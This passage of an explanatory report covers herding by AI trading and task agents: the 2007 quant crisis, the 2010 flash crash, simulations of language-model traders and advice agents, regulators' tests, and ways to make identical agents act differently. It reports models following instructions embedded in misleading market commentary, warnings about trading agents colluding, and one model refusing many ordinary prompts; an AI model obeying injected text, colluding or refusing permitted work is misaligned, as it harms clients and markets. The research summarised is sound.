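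Similar positions explain why so many funds lost money together while the market as a whole was rising. Friday's rebound is also consistent with forced selling, because prices should recover once the selling stops, whereas bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

Similarity does not explain who sold first, or why. It also does not explain the size of the losses, which depended on borrowing. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 percent in 2007, so funds needed to borrow more to make the same profit. A fund that held the same shares without debt could have waited until Friday and recovered most of its losses.

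### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is a joint report from September 2010 by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts fix a price now for settlement later, and investors use them to bet on the index or protect against a fall. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

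High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They keep their holdings small, so they soon began to sell, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster. The price of the contract fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

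At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. But in the market for individual shares, many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so sharply, and few serious offers remained. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their level minutes earlier, some at a penny or less, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

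Ross and colleagues cite the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules synchronising, and put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. The regulators' account only partly supports this. High-frequency traders had similar limits on their holdings, and many firms' systems paused for the same reason, so buyers withdrew at the same time. But the regulators traced the rush to sell to one badly designed program, and sales accelerated because two different kinds of program reinforced each other. More variety among the high-frequency traders would not have fixed a program that sold more in response to rapid reselling.

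Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders had not triggered the 2010 flash crash. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, which he had also done on the day of the crash. How much he contributed to it remains disputed.

### Language models as traders

Andrew Lo also tested language models as traders, with Ross and other colleagues. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations, which varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged five answers from each model in each situation. They then subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value could explain, and measured how closely the remainders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

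The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether capability was measured by an exam of knowledge and reasoning or by a rating based on users' votes. Neither measure tests trading. Coming from the same provider made no statistically significant difference. On average, the models' trades were correlated enough that even a very large group would have about half the variance of a single model, roughly the same as two independent traders.

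These results come from a small sample. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but reports results for seven. If one of the eight is missing, only three pairs share a provider, which is too few to rule out a real effect of sharing one. The two measures of capability also give conflicting results for one listed model, GPT-5.4 nano, which has the second-lowest exam score but the third-highest user rating.

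The meaning of the correlation is also uncertain. The subtraction removes the response to the price gap but leaves the responses to trends, volatility and analysts' views, which all the models saw. Capable models might interpret this information in the same sensible way. Weaker models might also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model. Averages of five answers will also be more alike than single trades, because averaging removes some of the random variation.

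### Accurate signals and misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then put language-model agents into simulated markets, each with a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The agents in each market were all copies of one model.

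The price stayed closer to the true value as language-model agents replaced random traders. In markets with no random traders, the average gap between the settled price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded more cautiously when it saw a gap. The agents' agreement helped here because they all pushed the price towards a roughly correct estimate.

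In another version, every agent also read eight comments in each round. When the comments were a mix of ordinary market remarks, the agents still traded in the right direction, although price swings grew with the agents' share of the market. The result was very different when all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. Suppose the true value is 120, the price is 100, and an agent sees an estimate of about 120. If the agent believes the comments, it values the asset at only 92 to 96 and sells when it should buy.

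When all the traders were language-model agents, the misleading comments raised the average gap between price and true value to between five and seven times the gap in a market of random traders. All the agents' orders pushed the price towards its true value under the ordinary comments, but under the misleading ones only 68 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders did, compared with 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

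The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in the text they read. That is a real weakness, but a different one from misjudging the news. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. They also never gave different agents conflicting comments, so the results cannot show how much of the harm came from sharing a message and how much came from believing a false one.

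The simulated market had no other informed investors to buy the asset when it was underpriced, and no lenders to force anyone to sell. The simulation shows how a shared error can move a price, but it does not test the loop of forced selling that made August 2007 so costly.

### Advice agents and automatic risk rules

In October 2026 Kohli modelled that loop directly, for AI agents that manage the savings of ordinary clients. The simulated market contains 20 large American shares and draws their underlying returns from real data for 1990 to 2022. In the main version the agents control 5 percent of the market. Each agent forms a view of the shares, adjusts its client's holdings, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately.

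Half of the agents sell when volatility rises. Thirty percent halve the client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, which increases trading at those times.

To work out how similar the agents' views are, Kohli uses this formula:

average correlation = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H)

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and c is the correlation between models from different providers. H is the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h = 0.4, takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, and derives H = 0.66 from the chatbot market, where one provider had about 80 percent of worldwide use in September 2026. The average correlation is then 0.49, so the effective number of independent decision-makers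 is about two, however many clients there are. Ten equally popular providers would raise that number only to about three.

The figure of two depends heavily on the assumed value of h. The effective number would be 1.5 if clients' own circumstances accounted for 20 percent of the variation, and about six if they accounted for 80 percent. The borrowed value of c matters less. Raising it from 0.48 to 0.78 would lower the effective number only to 1.8.

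In the model, these similar views move money from some shares to others rather than making the whole market fall. An agent that likes one company usually buys its shares with money from selling others, so thousands of agents with the same opinion crowd into one share and out of another. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once.

Kohli measures tail selling by how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days, and reports the fall that only the worst 1 percent of five-day periods exceed. This fall is 0.6 percent when the agents control 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they control 5 percent and 2.2 percent when they control 15 percent. It does not rise when clients are concentrated on fewer providers. Average volatility hardly reflects this risk, since over ten simulated years it was 19.5 percent without agents and 19.7 percent when they controlled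 15 percent of the market.

Speed also matters. Kohli compared the agents with an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, with clients spread across different days. The AI agents caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail selling, although the individual estimates are imprecise.

### What reduced the selling in the model

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated clients and market histories, so that differences between runs came from the remedy.

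| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Clients spread over ten equal providers | No measurable effect |
| Strong random variation added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| Trading breaker | −35% |
| Slower trades, varied settings and the breaker together | −63% |

When the agents' combined trades pass 20 percent of a day's normal volume, the breaker caps them at 10 percent. It was active on about 15 percent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 percent when combined with the other two measures, because they had already spread out the agents' sales. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, whereas random variation in the agents' views made them trade so much that it cost clients up to 2.3 percent a year.

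The best remedy depended on the rule. When every agent followed the volatility rule, varied settings reduced tail selling by 65 percent and slower trades reduced it by 19 percent. When every agent followed the loss rule, slower trades reduced tail selling by 34 percent, while varied settings had no clear effect. All agents see the same market volatility, so different settings make them respond at different levels. Losses already differ between clients because some hold more shares than others. Slower trades help by reducing the price fall that each large sale causes.

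Kohli also replayed seven real periods of market stress, adding agents that controlled 10 percent of the market. In 2020, the 20 shares fell 39.7 percent from peak to trough, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The three measures reduced this to about 2.5 points, give or take 2.6. The rules are most dangerous in fast crashes. In the slower crisis of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly less severe, because they had sold early and bought some shares back before the bottom.

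### How far the model can be trusted

All of these results come from simulations. The agents in Kohli's model follow equations and are not language models, and Kohli chose the proportion that uses each risk rule. Synchronised risk rules can be the main cause of market-wide selling only if real advice agents use such rules widely and with similar settings. The finding that varied settings help is also partly built into the model, because its agents start with the same settings.

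Another reason provider concentration has a weak effect is that agents in the main version mostly compare one share with another. In a separate test, Kohli made agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. When the error affected only the provider with 80 percent of clients, the agents lowered the market by 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal providers. A language model that rated all shares as too expensive might have a similar effect. When every provider's model made the same error, spreading clients across providers did not help.

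This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Ross and colleagues. Their market has one asset, so any shared opinion makes the agents buy or sell the whole market. With 20 different shares, agents can disagree with current prices without all leaving the market.

Kohli reran the comparison under 14 other sets of assumptions, varying such things as the number of agents and how strongly sales move prices. The three measures reduced tail selling by 59 to 70 percent every time. None of these tests added professional investors who might buy from the agents at low prices, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. The model also leaves out bonds and less widely traded shares, whose prices may react more strongly to forced sales.

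The main version of the model assumes that prices respond fairly gently to sales. A sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far, so each round of forced selling tends to do less damage than the last. When Kohli made price falls proportional to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, tail selling rose from 3.1 percent to 10.5 percent as the agents' share of the market grew from 5 to 20 percent.

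To find out what a regulator should watch, Kohli generated 240 artificial economies and tried to predict the tail selling in the second half of each from data on the first half. The concentration of providers did not help predict it. A measure that combined the agents' total trades with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent of the variation in tail selling. Regulators don't yet have total figures for AI agents' trades, but because the measure needs only totals, companies would not have to reveal what any client bought or sold.

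### Trading halts

A trading halt interrupts the cycle in which falling prices force more sales. It gives buyers time to notice that prices are low and borrowers time to find cash. In 2010, a five-second halt was enough for buyers to return to the futures market, because most of the traders were programs.

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. The flash crash did not trigger them, and regulators later lowered the thresholds and added price limits for individual shares. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. The 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

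Halts can also give traders a reason to act together. In January 2016 China introduced a system that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in a major share index and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. It said the limits had acted like a magnet, as investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that all know the threshold would have the same reason to sell early. Orders that build up during a halt can also arrive together when it ends, like retries after a server fault.

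Market-wide halts act only after a large fall. Kohli included the 7 percent rule in every simulation, but it began to matter only in the versions with stronger price effects and a risk rule for every agent. Kohli's own breaker acts earlier and restricts only the agents, so other investors can keep buying, but it requires someone to add up the agents' trades across competing companies every day. To protect clients' privacy, Kohli proposes adding random noise to the published total. With 10 million clients the noise made no difference, but with 100,000 and the strictest privacy setting, it activated the breaker on an extra 23 percent of days.

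### What the authorities have said and tested

The Bank of England has discussed these risks in public since at least May 2024, when Jonathan Hall gave the speech *Monsters in the deep?* Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. According to a summary by FIN, he warned that trading agents based on deep learning could make markets "brittle and highly correlated", and that their incentives might conflict with the public good.

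On 15 October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but that herding was one possible risk, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 1 April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet used AI agents in ways that threatened the system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

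Two weeks later the Bank announced tests. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected the committee's criticism that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She said the Bank was working with other countries' authorities to study how AI agents might affect trading, and that the tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

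The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. According to a project outline from BIS, the researchers plan to look for the causes of correlated decisions, test whether stress amplifies them and try ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

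In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for less risky tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She suggested using simulations to explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. She presented these as ideas to examine, not as plans for regulation.

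Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech that the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by then his concerns included collusion between trading agents and a threat to the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as well as greater volatility.

Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee assessed what could happen if many agents responded to similar information. It found that they could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A bank might then have less time to react when customers withdraw their money, even if every agent was doing what its owner wanted. However, the committee considered the current use of agents in critical financial functions limited.

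A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October gives some idea of how much freedom firms allow their agents. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46 percent of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22 percent and had broad autonomy at only 2 percent. These figures cover many kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many agents trade or how many trading agents share a model or a risk rule.

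The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on responsible use of AI on 10 June 2026. According to Business Quarter, the resulting 12 practices cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. A firm can do most of this on its own. The practices may prevent a badly designed program like the one that sold futures in 2010, but a firm's own tests cannot show whether its competitors' agents will sell on the same day.

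The central banks' tests could help fill that gap, but they have not yet produced public evidence. The launch announcement for Project Logos contains no results, and in late November Business Quarter still described the work as under way. Ross and colleagues used real language models but left out forced selling, which Kohli simulated without language models. An especially useful test would combine the two, first giving agents that share a model different risk rules, and then giving different models the same rule. This could show whether shared models or shared risk rules do more to deepen a crash.

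## Ways to make identical agents act differently

Copies of a model that read the same prompt have the same probability of making each choice. If they choose without seeing each other's choices, only chance can make their choices differ. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula showing that four such agents picking from four targets will all pick different ones at most 9.4 percent of the time. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors running a deterministic program cannot take on different roles, as *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) notes. To do better than chance, the agents need different inputs, or something outside them has to assign their choices.

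### Nine jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested what copies of a model do when a broken server starts working again. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs a round. Server B could process two jobs in every round. A server that received more requests than it could process filled its capacity at random and rejected the rest. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered.

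The agents first had to discover A's recovery. In one version, adding a 69-word note explaining that A could recover, but not when, cut the share of jobs that GPT-6 Luna failed to finish on time from 61 to 7 percent. A reminder of similar length about the report's age reduced it only to 52 percent.

In a version where neither server failed, showing agents the previous round's request counts synchronised their choices. All 16 Luna agents chose A, then the ten that A had rejected all moved to B, and then the eight with unfinished jobs all went back to A. Without the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

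To study crowding separately, the researchers scripted the first three rounds so that seven jobs were done, one of them on A. The other nine agents then made a final choice, with or without a record of the success on A. All nine had exactly the same prompt. If x of them request A and y request B, then:

jobs completed = min(x, 6) + min(y, 2)

If all nine agents choose A, six jobs finish and B is idle. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight jobs finish, which is the maximum. Agents that choose A independently with the same probability do best when that probability is about 0.74. They then complete 7.40 jobs on average and reach the maximum in only 54 percent of rounds.

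Nine agents on A are not at a Nash equilibrium, because each has a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there but would be certain to finish it if it alone switched to B. The agents could not have calculated this, because the prompt did not include the number of agents remaining.

The table shows the average number of jobs completed in that last round, over 24 groups per condition.

| Model | No record of A's success | Record shared | Record and a private random number |
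|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

After seeing the record, Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. Gemini sent 147 of its 216 requests to B, the smaller server, and the researchers could not explain why. Sharing the record clearly helped only Sol, whose agents had almost all stayed on B without it.

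Crowding onto A is harmless if A can finish everything in time. It did not lower Luna's or Haiku's results when only six jobs remained, or when the agents had a second round. But when A could process only three jobs, sharing the record reduced Luna's average from 4.71 to 3.75 jobs out of a possible five.

### The same numbers, grouped differently

The private random number in the last column came with no explanation, yet it brought Sol and Gemini close to the best that independent agents can do. To test whether having a number helped or whether the agents' numbers had to differ, Ezaki and colleagues generated 24 random numbers between 0 and 1 and used each one nine times. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, each had a different number. Both conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them.

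| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The overall share of requests sent to A hardly changed. Sol's agents sent 160 of 216 requests there when their group shared a number and 158 when the numbers differed. Gemini's agents sent 142 and 144, respectively.

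With a shared number, agents in a Sol group tended to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups, every agent chose A. In the other seven, nearly all chose B, and only two to four jobs finished. Sol therefore did worse with a shared number than with no number. With different numbers, nine Sol groups and 13 Gemini groups completed all eight jobs.

A related test suggests that Sol chose B only when its number was high. None of the 150 agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, but 44 of the 66 with a higher number did, although nobody had told them to use the number that way.

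Haiku ignored the private numbers and Luna nearly did. The agents in the Minority Game pilot had also mostly failed to use theirs. Opus was not in the grouping test, but in the five-model comparison it refused to answer in 72 of 216 cases when its prompt contained a number. An operator therefore has to check that each model responds to private numbers before relying on them.

### When an allocation rule backfires

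The researchers also tried telling agents what to do with their numbers. Under a partial rule, agents with a number below 0.22 had to use B and the rest could choose either. A complete rule also required the rest to use A. In all the groups below, each agent had its own number and saw the record of A's success.

| Model | Told that nine agents remained | No rule | Partial rule | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
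| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 6.00 | 7.33 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 6.25 | 5.25 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |

The partial rule backfired for Luna when the prompt left out the number of remaining agents. All 21 agents that had to use B did so, but so did 47 of the 87 that were free to choose. B received 5.7 requests on average but could process only two, while A had unused capacity. In the test that revealed the number of agents, 160 of the 174 free agents chose A, and the same rule helped. That test also used new random numbers, so the extra information may not fully explain the change.

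Sol and Haiku followed the complete rule exactly and still fell short of eight jobs, because the number of agents that draw below 0.22 varies. If none do, B is idle, and if five do, B rejects three of them. With fresh random numbers, the rule would average about 7.37 jobs.

### An identifier shared by the whole group

Models can also base their choices on a number that nobody intended as a source of randomness. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four agents a choice between participating and staying out. If f is the share that participates, the group's loss is:

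loss = (f − 1/3)²

Four agents that each participate independently with probability one third have an average loss of 0.056. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits like those software uses to label records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, usually treated the identifier as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of possible values.

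When each agent had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent choice. When the four agents shared one identifier, 91 percent of Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 percent expected from independent agents. Average participation stayed about the same, but the loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, more than if nobody had ever participated. A group loses 4/9 if everyone participates and 1/9 if nobody does, so groups that are always unanimous and participate a third of the time lose 0.22 on average.

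Different identifiers make agents act differently only if they differ in the part that the model uses. A common type begins with the time of its creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. The identifiers in the experiment, read as numbers, all fell in the lowest 1 percent of possible values. With these identifiers, more than 90 percent of agents participated, and the loss rose to 0.385 for Sol and 0.368 for Gemini.

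Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Labelling the identifier as belonging to a record instead of an agent reduced unanimity among Sol groups to 59 percent. When the prompt contained both a shared record identifier and the agent's own identifier, the agents mostly used their own.

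Giving each agent an explicit random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated exactly when their private number was below one third. The researchers recommend that trusted software generate a fresh number for each decision instead of leaving the model to find its own randomness.

### Rankings and roles

Independent private numbers cannot guarantee that all eight jobs finish, because each agent acts without knowing the others' numbers. In a method described by Patil and colleagues, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, so every agent can work out the same ranking. On the two servers, the two agents with the lowest numbers could use B and the other seven could use A, which would complete eight jobs every time. The broadcast takes one round of messages. Agents could instead choose one after another, but that takes one round per agent, and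 they would first have to agree on an order.

Patil and colleagues tested rankings with small trained networks, not language models. In a game where two players must choose different actions, the method succeeded every time, while deterministic copies without it did no better than chance.

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that two agents may draw the same number and then have to detect the match. If nine agents each draw a whole number from 1 to 100, at least two will match about 31 percent of the time. Longer numbers make a match very unlikely.

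Fixed roles can make identical agents act differently without exchanging messages, but naming the roles is not enough. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model try to collect eight balls in ten steps. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With randomness at its lowest setting, they never finished, even when one was called Leader and the other Follower, names that did not specify which balls each should take.

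The agents did much better when the prompt told them to work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part that matched their role. On tasks that sometimes required different choices and sometimes the same one, they succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for agents that tried to predict each other. Similarity helps this method because copies are likely to come up with the same division, but someone must first give each agent a different role.

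### Turns, reservations and schedulers

The table compares what several methods could achieve for the nine agents and two servers, assuming every agent follows the rules and the information is correct.

| Method | Jobs completed per round | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Private random numbers | 7.40 on average | A separate number for each agent |
| Rotation | 8 | A different position for each agent in a common timetable |
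| Reservations | 8 | A shared record of free places |
| Central scheduler | 8 | Current data on all jobs and servers |
| One fixed price per server | 6 or 2 | Public prices |
| Auction | 8 | A bid from each agent and a rule for ties |

With rotation, six agents could use A in each round, two could use B and one could wait. If they all move one position along after every round, each agent waits once in nine rounds. Reading the same clock does no harm because each agent has a different position.

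Cigler and Faltings (2014) show in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* that identical agents can build such a timetable themselves. Their agents share a few radio channels and watch a signal unrelated to the channels, such as a clock or the last digits of a share price. For each value of the signal, every agent starts with a randomly chosen channel. Agents that collide each give up their channel with some probability. Agents without a channel look for free ones, until each channel has exactly one user. Different agents win channels under different values of the signal, so a signal with more values divides access more fairly.

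According to Cigler and Faltings, simple random access uses only about 37 percent of a channel's capacity, and a real wireless network that used their method carried two to three times as much traffic. But the agents need many rounds to learn, so the method would not have helped with a single round left. It also relies on trusting agents to give way. An agent that refuses can keep a channel for itself, because the others do better by avoiding it than by colliding with it.

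Reservations work even if every agent wants the same thing. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes 16 Claude agents that wrote a large program together. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software managing the folder accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to pick a different task. Failed claims take time. If nine copies work down the same list of nine tasks, they make 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 attempts before each has a task.

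The method stopped working when the agents had to get their program to compile Linux, which was in effect one large task. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having the test software give each agent a different random selection of files and compile the rest with an established compiler. The agents then found different bugs because they had different inputs.

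With a central scheduler, agents don't choose their own servers. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns each job to a server and subtracts the capacity it will use before assigning the next. They propose testing it against a simple scheduling program, which might do just as well. Both need current information. A scheduler using the old status report would have sent nothing to A and completed two jobs instead of eight. A scheduler is also a single point of failure, since its mistakes affect every agent and an outage stops them all.

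### Prices, bids and queues

Prices, the usual way to ration something scarce, can move identical agents all together. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 to each of the nine agents, and the operator charges 3 to use A and 4 to use B. Agents that pick the cheaper server all choose A. If the operator raises A's price to 5, they all choose B. At equal prices, they all break the tie the same way and again choose the same server. No pair of fixed prices produces the seven-to-two split, and changing the prices after each round only moves the agents together, much as delay reports once moved the ARPANET's traffic.

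Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) show in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* that buyers with different valuations can still all ask for the same item. In their example, each buyer values a popular item and a different second item equally. At the equilibrium prices, every buyer is indifferent between the two, so all of them might ask for the popular one. They also prove that if buyers' valuations differ irregularly enough, demand for each item exceeds supply by at most one. Agents with identical valuations cannot meet this condition, but agents that act for different clients might, if they take account of each client's deadline and budget.

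A queue separates the nine agents without changing the price. If they choose one at a time and A closes when it is full, the first six take A, the next two take B, and the ninth gets no place. The agents still follow the same rule, but the later ones face a different situation. A queue takes time and favours whoever arrives first. When buyers want different items, the price may also have to change after each sale. Cohen-Addad, Eden and colleagues (2015) show in *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* that prices based on the remaining stock can guarantee the best total value if each buyer wants one item, though not in every kind of market.

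In an auction, agents report how much a place is worth to them and an auctioneer assigns the places. Identical agents submit identical bids, so the auctioneer needs a lottery or some other tie-breaking rule to separate them. If the bids differ, the auctioneer can give the places to the most urgent jobs. *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a mobile network where one agent regularly auctions computing power and bandwidth. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a simple auction of this kind, bidders gain nothing by misreporting what a place is worth to them.

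Bidding also adds communication. *Agora* (2026), a system that auctions reasoning tasks to AI models, needs one extra query per task for each model that could do it. With 100 tasks and ten eligible models for each, that means 1,000 queries before any work begins.

An operator needs no tie-breaking rule for a resource it can divide, such as bandwidth, because equal bids can receive equal shares. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a mechanism that gives each agent a share in proportion to its bid. If selfish bidders account for their own effect on the price, total value can fall, but to no less than three quarters of the maximum.

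Some pricing methods may seem unfair. *Multidimensional Dynamic Pricing for Welfare Maximization* (2016) gives each buyer different random prices, which separate buyers much as private random numbers would, but people may object to paying more than others for the same service. Prices can also favour those with more money. In *Congestion-Based Slot Pricing in a Railway Auction Game* (2026), agents for large train operators kept requesting many slots despite a penalty for whoever requested the most.

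An auctioneer can fail, as can a scheduler, so an operator could give each agent a private random number in advance and a complete rule for using it if the auctioneer or scheduler does not respond. If the nine agents followed that rule, they would still complete about 7.4 jobs on average, compared with six if they all went to A.

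## When a mix of different models reduces the risk

Running agents on different models can also make them act differently, without random numbers, a timetable or an auctioneer. This helps only if the models respond differently to the same event. If two models both read that server A is lightly loaded and send their jobs there, A is as crowded as if they were copies of the same model, even if they come from rival companies, write in different styles and disagree about trivia.

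Using models from different developers is one of the less reliable ways to reduce the risk. In Kohli's simulated market, spreading clients over ten equal providers had no measurable effect on forced selling, but giving the agents different settings for their risk rules halved it. Giving agents different information can help even when they all use the same model, as when only some of the drivers in the two-road game received the warning. Having agents act at different times helps if the resource can finish one batch of work before the next arrives, which is true of short requests but not of cars that charge for two hours. Different prompts or personas sometimes make copies of a model agree less. Different training data might also help, but developers rarely disclose their data, so an operator can't choose models on that basis.

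The models also have to behave differently under stress. Two trading agents that choose different shares on ordinary days will still sell at the same time in a crash if they follow the same rule for selling when volatility rises.

### How much a second model helps

Imagine a large population of agents split evenly between two models, with every agent sending a request half the time. Two agents picked at random run on the same model in half of all cases, and their choices then have a correlation of ρw (within a group). Otherwise the correlation is ρb (between groups). The average correlation is therefore (ρw + ρb)/2. With k equally common models it is:

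average correlation = ρb + (ρw − ρb)/k

Adding a second model removes half of the gap between ρw and ρb, and adding a third removes only another sixth. The average correlation never falls below ρb, however many models the operator adds, so mixing models doesn't help if ρb is as high as ρw.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 agents and a service with a capacity of 60. Agents that run the same model share a probability drawn from the same beta distribution, which gives a correlation of 0.2 within each model.

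| Population | Average correlation | Demand above 60 | Demand above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents on one model | 0.2 | 35% | 3% |
| 50 agents on each of two unrelated models | 0.1 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 50 agents on each of two models that lean opposite ways | About 0 | 1% | Almost never |

Adding an unrelated second model prevents fewer than a quarter of the overloads, but it makes the largest ones about ten times rarer, because those happen only when both models' agents surge at once.

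In the last row, whenever one group becomes more likely to send a request, the other becomes less likely by the same amount. The surges cancel, and the service does slightly better than with 100 independent agents. Opposing crowds steady the Minority Game in the same way. The groups must be similar in size, though. If 80 agents shift one way and 20 the other, the average correlation is about 0.07, enough to multiply the variance of demand by eight.

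Mixing real models may help much less. Chen measured test-error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. If agents' choices were equally correlated, a large population from one family would be equivalent to 1.9 independent agents, an even mix of two families to 2.0, and an unlimited number of families to 2.2. An operator who expects a second supplier to double the number of independent agents should therefore first measure ρb, the correlation between families, for the agents' actual choices.

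### A better algorithm and a worse result

Variety can also improve decisions when nothing is overloaded. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate. Each firm's interviewers rank the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise, and the two firms' interviewers make independent mistakes. An algorithm available to both firms ranks the excellent candidate first 80 percent of the time, but gives both the same ranking.

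The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

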